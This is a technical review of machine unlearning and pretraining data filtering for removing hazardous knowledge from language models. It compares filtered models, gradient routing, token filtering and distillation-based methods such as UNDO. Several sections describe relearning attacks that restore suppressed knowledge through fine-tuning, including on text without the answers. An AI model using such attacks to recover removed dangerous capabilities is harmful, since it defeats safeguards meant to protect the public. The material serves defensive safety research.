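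For a developer who wants to prevent misuse, circuit breaking has the advantage here. Judged against retraining, it is the other way round. A model retrained without the biology papers would read the abstract and answer the question, much as the filtered models did, so a model that cannot do so has moved away from the reference. Scoring an unlearning method by its failure on questions with the text supplied would reward it for damaging reading comprehension on one subject. A filtered model shows how high the score with the text should be. (Developers who keep their weights private may even want this behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.)

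### Can the filtered model count as a retrained model?

Although O'Brien and colleagues were not studying unlearning, they note that their models "offer a test-bed for studying machine unlearning algorithms". None of the common unlearning benchmarks includes a separately pretrained reference model, but *Deep Ignorance* provides an original model and several filtered ones with the same architecture, total number of training tokens and broad training recipe. Most of the released models also come with checkpoints saved during training.

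These filtered models only approximate retrained models, even when the request is to delete $F$, the set of everything the filter removed. $F$ also contains much more than the material on the subject.

#### Too much removed

The researchers chose to remove too much so that they would miss as little as possible. The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in their labelled test set, but when the set included web pages, only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. That share is probably lower in the real corpus. For another model, they used the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, which removed a document only if the classifier rated some part of it more likely than not to be relevant. This removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the strong filter, which used the keyword list alone. If the classifier is roughly right, nearly nine in ten of the documents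 that the strong filter removed were not about the subject.

The keyword list includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), and any two of these are enough to exclude a page.

Suppose the original model answers 60% of a set of ordinary questions about blood correctly, and a model retrained on everything except the dangerous documents answers 59%. The filtered model, whose training data also lacks thousands of harmless pages on the subject, answers 52%. If the filtered model is the reference, an unlearning method that preserves this knowledge, and so scores 59%, appears to have stopped 7 points short. A cruder method that damages knowledge of blood and scores 52% appears to match the reference. Over-filtering therefore favours unlearning methods that damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A narrower filter reduces this error but leaves more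 of the dangerous documents in the training data. *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens.

#### The same number of tokens

Removing documents shortens the corpus, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted every model to train on 550 billion tokens. They therefore trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, and the model had to read about 42 billion of them twice, or 9%. (Documents with several technical terms may be longer than average, which would raise that share.)

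Repeating some of the retained documents in training matters little for general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating data brought diminishing returns only after about four passes. The repetition matters more for tests on individual passages. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has been trained on twice, so the filtered model will have a lower loss on some retained documents than a model retrained on one pass. An unlearned model could therefore differ from the filtered model on these documents even if the unlearning worked.

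Training the filtered model on fewer tokens would have avoided the repetition, but the model would also have had less general language training. Any gap between the models would then have reflected both the shorter training and the missing biology. The classical definition of unlearning requires the same training procedure but doesn't specify whether that means the same number of passes over the data or the same number of tokens.

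With the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed documents in the last stage. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, they added documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had approved. The difference between the filtered model and the original therefore combines the effects of removing some documents and adding others. Because the added documents contain the flagged vocabulary, they probably make that difference smaller.

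Another of their experiments gives some reason to take this seriously. They added documents with deliberately false biology to the last stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. The false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that familiarity with biological vocabulary was enough to help the models guess. True text on neighbouring subjects could presumably have the same effect.

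#### One run per setting

O'Brien and colleagues released one model for each setting. The error bars in their charts come from repeating the attacks on that model, not the pretraining, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with another random start. The strongly and weakly filtered models also seem to share their first 500 billion tokens of training, because the released files include only one such checkpoint with that filter. If so, these two models are even less informative about variation between runs.

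How much it matters to have only one reference model depends on the size of the difference being measured. The strong filter lowered the cloze score by nearly 12 points, which a different random start is unlikely to explain. But the four filtered models' multiple-choice scores lie within 3 points of one another, and with 868 questions the sampling error on each is about 1.6 points. An unlearned model that scores 2 points above the reference could therefore be as close to it as a second retrained model would be. Tests that compare distributions, such as $\hat{\varepsilon}$ or KLoM, need more than one reference model.

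A $476,000 compute contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. At that rate, repeating the full set five times would cost about $2.4 million, and with five models on each side the largest finite $\hat{\varepsilon}$ would still be only about 1.4.

As a precaution, the researchers also withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Someone testing an unlearning method therefore can't simply give it the exact documents that only the original model was trained on.

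### What developers have published

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

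Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding harmful documents on synthetic examples written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94. They also tried having the larger model recheck the classifier's results. Models pretrained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on harmful questions than models pretrained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples. A filter's score on labelled documents may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will learn from the filtered corpus, and the only sure way to find out is to pretrain the model.

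On WMDP questions, their chosen filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each), removing a third of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above guessing. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on its multiple-choice questions and all of it on the cloze test, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. At the chosen setting, filtering caused no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. Results for mathematics were noisy across settings.

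Chen and colleagues kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. This avoids repetition, but it means the filtered model was trained on documents that the unfiltered model was not. As a stand-in for a retrained model, it therefore has the same weakness as the weak filter's last stage, but across the whole corpus. They also showed that changing the filter's threshold trades off removing harmful knowledge against keeping useful knowledge, so each threshold produces a different filtered model, which would be a different reference. They left relearning to future work.

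OpenAI has published less about what its filters achieve. The *gpt oss* model card, for a pair of open-weight models, says OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Halving a dataset reduces how often a model is trained on a fact, but it does not produce a model that was never trained on it. The *gpt 5* system card says OpenAI uses classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of training.

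O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A developer's filtered model can't serve as a reference unless the developer also releases an unfiltered model trained the same way. *Deep Ignorance* released both models for a topic filter, at 6.9 billion weights. Anthropic has described its matched pairs but reports only their scores.

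## What does a filtered model learn from the data the filter misses?

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, and 10,000 of them (1%) are about the topic to be removed. A filter with 95% recall removes 9,500 of these and misses 500. If its precision is 50%, only half of the documents it removes are on topic, so it also removes 9,500 harmless ones. The filtered model then trains on 981,000 documents, including the 500 the filter missed. A perfectly retrained model would train on 990,000, none of them on topic. These figures are invented, but they are close to those of the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*.

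The 500 missed documents are false negatives. If the filter misses 5% of on-topic documents at random, a fact that appears in 20 of these documents has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of remaining in the filtered data, and a fact that appears in only two has a chance of about 10%. Common facts therefore tend to remain at a much lower frequency, while the filter removes most rare ones.

The 9,500 harmless documents are false positives, less than 1% of the harmless text. Losing them would hardly matter if they were spread evenly across subjects, but filters make these mistakes on documents that resemble the filtered topic. If all 9,500 came from a neighbouring subject with 20,000 documents, the model would lose nearly half of its text on that subject.

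| Source of error | Filtered model, compared with a perfectly retrained one | Effect on the judgement of an unlearning method |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on-topic documents | Knows more about the topic | Incomplete forgetting can look complete |
| Harmless documents removed | Knows less about neighbouring subjects | Damage to those subjects can look correct |
| Harmless documents that imply a withheld fact | No difference, as long as the filter keeps them | Zero knowledge is the wrong target |

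On an exam that mixes the topic with its neighbours, the first two errors can cancel out. The filtered model may then get the right total score despite both errors, so it is safer to score the topic and its neighbours separately.

### How much does a small remainder teach?

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured what a model learns when only a fraction of a skill's examples remain. In their main experiment, models learned chess from records of games, and the skill was getting out of check. The models still read every move, but training ignored their errors in predicting most replies to check. Marosi and Antal kept a fraction $f$ of those replies and compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. The log odds that a model prefers a legal escape to an illegal move then change by

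$$\ln\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples teach. As the chess models improved, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015.

Suppose a model trained on all the replies gives legal escapes 95% of the probability in some position (odds of 19 to 1). For a weaker model, with $\tau = 0.15$, training on only 5% of the replies gives 77%, and training on none gives 71%. For a stronger model, with $\tau = 0.015$, the same two cases give 55% and 22%. The 5% that the filter misses therefore makes little difference to the weaker model, but it accounts for more than half of the probability the stronger model gives legal escapes. If topics in ordinary text behave the same way, a filter with fixed recall gives a worse reference as models improve.

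It is quite uncertain whether that condition holds. The formula predicted the results for chess, and for country capitals in models with 7 billion weights, using only a model trained on all the examples and a model trained on none. For other skills, it needed extra fitted values.

High recall also helps less than expected when the unwanted material is common. About 94% of the chess data came from games that contain a check. If a filter catches 95% of those games and new games replace them, the share of check positions falls only to about 48% of its original level. For a topic in 1% of documents, the same recall reduces the share to about 5% of its original level.

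Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus where filtering had cut text about the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share. The model predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good on other text. When asked to write Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. They did not train a model of this size without any Rust text, so it is unclear how much of the remaining skill came from the 3% and how much from other programming languages.

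### Gradient routing with partly labelled data

Some researchers have looked for training methods that tolerate missed documents. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the label on a piece of text determines which weights the text can change. The researchers tested this on a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about 20% of the data. They added extra units to some layers and routed to those units what the model learned from selected words in the labelled forget stories. After training, they deleted the units and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

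With every forget story labelled, filtering was the method most resistant to retraining on 64 forget stories. When only part of the forget set was labelled and the remaining stories were treated as ordinary training data, gradient routing raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did, both before and after that retraining. It also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep.

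Filtering loses its effect quickly here partly because the topic is common. If the labels miss a tenth of the forget stories, the missed ones make up 2% of the original corpus, which is twice the size of the whole topic in the million-document example. These early results come from a very small model and are weak evidence of how fast filtering would fail on a rare topic.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradient routing to what they call absorption. Labelled stories create units that help predict unlabelled stories on the same topic too, so the model's other weights have less to learn from those stories. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed only 20 words related to virology. After they deleted the units and retrained the model on two virology documents, its loss was 0.182 nats higher than before on virology text and 0.032 higher on general web text. Leaving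 the 20 words out of the loss calculation barely changed the increase on virology text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measurement for rarer subjects, and also tests a later method based on gradient routing. Its models had 800 million weights and were trained on general text plus four specialised subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, which together had 1% as much text as the general data. With half the labels missing, models trained on filtered data had the same loss on the subjects they were supposed to lack as an unfiltered model after 85% of its training, a compute ratio of 0.85. The model trained with gradient routing had a ratio of 0.60.

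With complete labels, filtering worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on a specialised subject mostly by learning general language, which filtering does not remove, while large models also learn what is specific to the subject. The results at 2 billion weights and above come from single runs.

### Selective gradient masking

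*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer block for the forget topic. When the model trains on a document labelled as forget material, all the weights contribute to the predictions, but only the reserved ones change. When it trains on a document confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off. It trains normally on the rest, which is unlabelled. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

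They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-weight model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They had made the Spanish stories by translating the English ones, so they had perfect labels and could hide as many of them as they liked. They called the Spanish stories with hidden labels undiscovered. Filtering became much less effective when even a little Spanish was undiscovered, while the effectiveness of masking declined slowly. With 1% undiscovered, the masked model knew almost as little Spanish as a perfectly filtered one. It was somewhat worse at English, about as good as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

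To measure how much of the undiscovered Spanish reached the weights that stay in the model, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, then plotted loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. With 20% of the Spanish undiscovered, the masked model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage of 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the missed text trains the model normally. The masked model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% undiscovered, and it was higher in smaller models.

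The second experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Shilov and colleagues didn't add labelling errors, because they expected articles in other categories to contain some biology anyway. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher number means more knowledge lost.

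| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and so saw more general text. The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one but far more of the neighbouring subjects. The weak filter therefore looks like the better reference for biology removal, unless the last few per cent of biology matter a lot.

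Masking removed the most biology, but it isn't necessarily the best reference, because its model was trained on biology articles and then had some weights deleted, while a retrained model is produced differently. Deleting weights can also inflate the loss by making the model give relevant words extremely low probabilities, so Shilov and colleagues corrected for this before measuring. On Wikipedia they had no perfectly filtered model for comparison, so we can't tell whether 99% is too much.

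In relearning tests, the masked model and the strictly filtered model both took 350 steps to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU took 50.

The undiscovered Spanish stories were a random sample, but a real filter probably misses particular kinds of document. A filter trained on papers, for example, might miss forum posts written in slang, and a fact that appears only in such posts would stay fully in the training data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes random label noise from systematic blind spots, and its experiments use monitors that have blind spots. Its models have up to 32 billion weights, but the experiments add modules to an already pretrained model, so they don't show how masking would work in pretraining at that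 size.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a harmless document contains one sentence on the unwanted topic, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the rest of the page with it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though its training data contained French mostly as short quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine and keep the related topic of biology.

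To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that can often be described in words. They found about 600 medical features and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" is labeled and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

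They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. Removal also replaces the tokens in the text with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about the medical words by reading them.

In a model with 521 million weights, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as model size increased. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

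The document-filtered and token-filtered models could both be called "a model without medicine", but they are very different references. Part of the gap in loss between them must come from medical passages that the document filter left in. But token filtering can also remove more than retraining without medical documents would. A model retrained that way would still meet words like "fever" in novels and learn when to predict them, while token filtering may train a model not to predict them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours their masking method. They also tested the models on two medical exams, where both kinds of filtering led to scores near chance, so the choice of reference matters less on those exams than for loss.

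They tested imperfect labels by flipping some of them at random. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and each label is flipped with probability $r$, the error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less.

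A poor classifier can still be useful if it marks tokens as medical on weaker evidence. This removes more harmless text, but in tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, larger models recovered much of what was lost by learning from the remaining text. Performance still fell across the board. For someone who wants a reference model, this trades false negatives (medical text that stays in) for false positives (harmless text that is removed).

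Rathi and Radford warn that the improvement with size might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite data poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If ordinary facts behave similarly, the number of missed documents matters more than their share of the corpus. With a corpus ten times larger, the filter in the opening example would miss 5,000 documents instead of 500.

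### Facts that harmless documents imply

A filter that removes every document stating a fact can still leave hints about it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can put together a fact that no single training document contains. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between well-known cities and five unnamed places, such as "City 50337". Each place had about 5,000 training examples, which gave its distance to known cities at least 2,000 km away. City 50337 was Paris, but the training data never named it. When later asked which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there, without any distances in the prompt, the model answered correctly more often than the baseline.

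GPT-3.5 could also report the bias of a coin after training only on individual flips, and define some mathematical functions after training on pairs of inputs and outputs, though it failed to learn other functions. GPT-4 did better on the tasks where the researchers compared the two, so newer models may do better still.

The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for filtering. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to connect it to a new name, whereas a filtered model would have to infer something it had never learned. The experiment also supplied its hints as thousands of examples in one format, while hints about a real withheld fact would be scattered through a huge corpus. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how well the ability extends to more complex facts.

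Later work has found related abilities. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose the risky option in every example could sometimes describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples.

Marosi and Antal came closer to filtering by training some of their chess models from scratch only on games in which no check ever occurs. These models learned much, but not all, of how to answer a check. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the played move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. They were also worse at telling legal moves from illegal ones. When tested on pairs of positions where the legal move in one was the illegal move in the other, they preferred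 the legal move both times in 65% to 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for the models trained on all games.

If a perfectly retrained model can infer a withheld fact, a filtered model that also infers it is not in error. But the filtered model may be unable to infer it, because the filter's false positives may include the documents that contain the hints. In the opening example, the 9,500 harmless documents that the filter discarded are the ones closest to the topic, so they are the most likely to contain such hints. A researcher who also wants the hints removed can count the documents that contain them as part of $S^{\text{full}}$, which makes removing them correct.

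## If an unlearned model behaves like a filtered one, has it forgotten?

An unlearned model that behaves like a filtered one has not necessarily forgotten, because two models can give nearly identical outputs and still differ in how quickly further training restores a removed subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues tested this under conditions that favoured unlearning. They had a true retrained model and trained the original to copy its outputs until almost no measurable difference remained.

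### Copying a retrained model's outputs

In their first experiment, they pretrained a model with 100 million weights on about 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. This was the original model, and Korean was the capability to remove. The retrained model had the same architecture, but they pretrained it on a billion tokens of English alone.

They then fine-tuned the original model to copy the retrained one, a method known as distillation. They gave both models the same English and Korean passages, and each update moved the original model's next-token probabilities closer to the retrained model's, as measured by KL divergence. As a control, they also distilled the retrained model into a model that started from random weights. In both cases the KL divergence fell towards zero.

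Finally, they ran a relearning test on the retrained model and both students, fine-tuning each for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and highlighted, at each point, the rate that had recovered the most Korean. The student that began as the original model relearned Korean quickly, and it was the fastest of the three at every learning rate. The student that began from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the retrained model.

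The two students copied the same teacher on the same text, so the difference comes from the weights they started with. Fine-tuning trained the original model to stop predicting Korean but left enough of the language in the weights for further training to recover it.

The arithmetic experiment used a model with 300 million weights. The original model learned all four operations from equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. The retrained model learned only addition and subtraction, with more English text replacing the multiplication and division data. The researchers again distilled the retrained model into both kinds of student, then fine-tuned the retrained model and both students on about 2 million tokens that included multiplication and division. The student that began as the original model quickly regained those two operations, while the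 other student learned them about as slowly as the retrained model did.

In the language experiment, the retrained model had seen half as many tokens as the original. A model with more training may learn anything new faster, including Korean, but this probably doesn't explain the gap in relearning. The gap also appeared in the arithmetic experiment, where the original and retrained models each trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens. And in the language experiment, the student with random weights made a full pass over the English and Korean text, so it had processed about as many tokens as the original model, yet it relearned no faster than the retrained one. The missing billion tokens matter more if someone wants to use the retrained model's exact relearning speed as a target, since nobody knows how another billion tokens of English would change that speed.

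These were weak models. The original model's average loss on English was 4.94 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for the correct token. The experiments also had perfectly clean boundaries between what to keep and what to remove. They are good evidence that matching outputs can leave knowledge behind, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much would remain in a large model.

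### What a relearning gap proves

A difference in relearning speed between unlearned and retrained models is also evidence against unlearning under the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, provided the definition applies to weights and not only to outputs. If the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights satisfy the definition, they still satisfy it after identical fine-tuning, because processing both in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart.

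Let $R$ be the set of models whose Korean loss falls below some level within 100 steps of fine-tuning. Suppose nine in ten unlearned models belong to $R$, but one in ten retrained models does. With $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ is then at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Comparing only the two groups' outputs before fine-tuning could give an $\varepsilon$ near zero.

So a good score on KLoM or U-LiRA leaves open whether a model would relearn like a retrained one. A researcher with a reference model needs to compare it with the unlearned model twice, before relearning and after. (Agreement on one set of texts may also fail to carry over to other phrasings of the same facts, which is a separate problem.)

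### Relearning from text without the answers

Relearning tests are ambiguous when the fine-tuning text contains the answers to the test questions, because the model may be learning those answers for the first time. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by fine-tuning on related text that lacks the answers.

In one test, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they chose one book, set aside every question and answer that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When given a list that began with the first title, the original model continued with the second, and the unlearned model continued with "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", the model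 gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. When the unlearning had been light, this fine-tuning recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made them harder to recover.

They did the same with WMDP and Zephyr-7B. They picked 15 questions, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model turn them into general paragraphs that did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 then graded the model's free-form answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 for the original model, 1.27 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after the unlearned model was fine-tuned on the general paragraphs. The final score is higher than the original, so some of the rise may come from something other than recovered knowledge. For example, Zephyr's original answers included partial refusals, and fine-tuning may have made it more willing to answer.

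An artificial example suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B memorise strings of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearn them. They fine-tuned the unlearned model for 17 steps on strings that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed. The model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the memorised strings, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less probable but had not removed the link between them.

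The pair came back in 20% of tests after fine-tuning on strings of women's names and in 9% after fine-tuning on gibberish, compared with zero before any fine-tuning. Gibberish doesn't show that "Mark" follows "Anthony", so in that 9% of tests the information must have come from the weights.

A filtered model makes this kind of test easier to interpret. Text without the answers should teach it little, and consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues found that Wikipedia text left their filtered models' biology scores unchanged. But related text can help a model guess. Suppose fine-tuning on general articles raises the filtered model's score on a test from 30% to 34% and the unlearned model's from 30% to 48%. Because the filtered model also gained 4 points, only about 14 of the unlearned model's 18 points are a sign of retained knowledge, whereas a researcher without the filtered model might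 count all 18.

### Distilling a model after unlearning it

Developers without a retrained model to copy can copy an unlearned one instead. Lee and colleagues call this Unlearn-and-Distill. They apply one of three ordinary unlearning methods to the original model, then distil the result into a randomly initialised student using unlabelled pretraining text.

Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Maximum entropy pushes the model's predictions on forget text towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary, while training normally on retained text. RMU works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. It draws a random vector $u$ and minimises

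$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is forget text, $x_r$ is retained text, $h$ gives the activations at a chosen layer and $h_0$ gives the activations at that layer before unlearning. The number $c$ sets the size of the random vector, and $w$ sets how strongly the method protects retained text. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text is about the removed subject.

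The attack without answers worked only partly on RMU. Hu and colleagues easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences on the subject, so how RMU is judged depends partly on the form of the questions.

In the language experiment, 100 steps of the maximum-entropy method raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Models of this family have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly over that many tokens gives a loss of 12.45, so the model was almost guessing uniformly on Korean. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean to about 35 nats. Neither method is designed to match the loss a retrained model would have.

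The unlearned models relearned the removed material quickly. After distillation into random weights, the students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment. Before distillation, the RMU model scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while the maximum entropy model scored 80% and 1.3%. A student can learn whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal, so the success of distillation depends on how thorough the first unlearning step was.

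Slow relearning doesn't make such a student equivalent to a retrained model. The student copied a teacher that spread its guesses over the whole vocabulary whenever it read Korean, and a model that had never read Korean would not have learned to do that. A student could therefore match the retrained model's relearning curve and still produce different outputs, whereas in the copying experiment the outputs matched and the relearning curves differed.

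### UNDO

Distilling into random weights takes about as much computation as pretraining. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model only partly and then use distillation to repair it. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind that normally initialises a network. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the result is a fresh random model. For example, take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$.

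The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher for its damaged copy. Distillation continues until the copy recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or completes one pass over the pretraining data.

To measure robustness, they put the result on a scale between the unlearned model and the retrained one:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

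where $P$ is performance on the removed material after relearning. If relearning takes the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication, the retrained model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, the score is $(65-80)/(50-80) = 0.5$. More damage raised this score and also lengthened the repair. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one.

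At its strongest setting, UNDO reportedly matched the robustness of a model retrained with perfect data filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires deciding whether to keep each document.

The compute figure is a count of training steps, which probably understates UNDO's compute because each distillation step also runs the teacher on the same text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token, and the teacher adds two more, an increase of a third. The arithmetic experiment used the same batch size for pretraining and distillation, so a run with 60% of the steps would take about 80% of the operations, and one with 80% of the steps would take slightly more than full retraining. The language experiment used smaller batches for distillation, which reduces UNDO's compute per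 step.

The WMDP results are less impressive. The researchers could not pretrain Gemma-2-2B themselves, so they took the published model, unlearned it with maximum entropy or RMU, and applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, about 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in pretraining. UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5 points on average, and other robust methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. With more damage, at $\alpha = 0.6$, the model did not recover, and its MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, no better than guessing.

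They blame the short distillation, and expect companies with more compute and the original corpus to do better. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show it. They also had no filtered version of Gemma-2-2B to compare with, so the evidence that UNDO matches filtered retraining comes only from the language and arithmetic models.

The WMDP tests used seven kinds of relearning attack, which differed in the training text, its format and whether the attacker first shrank the weights slightly. Defences that resisted some of these attacks failed against others. One defence, which adds noise to a model's activations, was much weaker when the attacker shrank the weights first. Anyone who compares an unlearned model with a reference after only one kind of relearning could easily choose a kind that the unlearning method happens to resist.

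### Filtering by other means

Some readers of the paper have asked whether distilling an unlearned model is just a form of data filtering. An RMU model roughly produces noise on text that looks dangerous and behaves normally on the rest, so a student that copies it gets useful targets for harmless passages and useless ones for dangerous passages. A developer might get much the same result by training a classifier on the same few labelled examples and removing the passages it flags from the training data. Needing only a few labels would then not be an advantage of distillation over filtering, because the classifier could label the rest of the corpus.

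The researchers answer that a teacher's predictions reveal more than the text does. Suppose a company has laboratories in Leeds and York, and the York one is secret. The developer filters out every sentence about York but keeps "The company's laboratory is in Leeds". When predicting the last word, a teacher trained on text about both sites might give Leeds a probability of 0.5 and York 0.4. A student trained to copy those predictions learns about York as well as Leeds, which it would not learn from the sentence alone. Filtering followed by distillation would therefore leak the secret, even with a perfect filter. Unlearning York in the teacher first would prevent the leak, provided that the unlearning changes the teacher's predictions on innocent sentences like this one.

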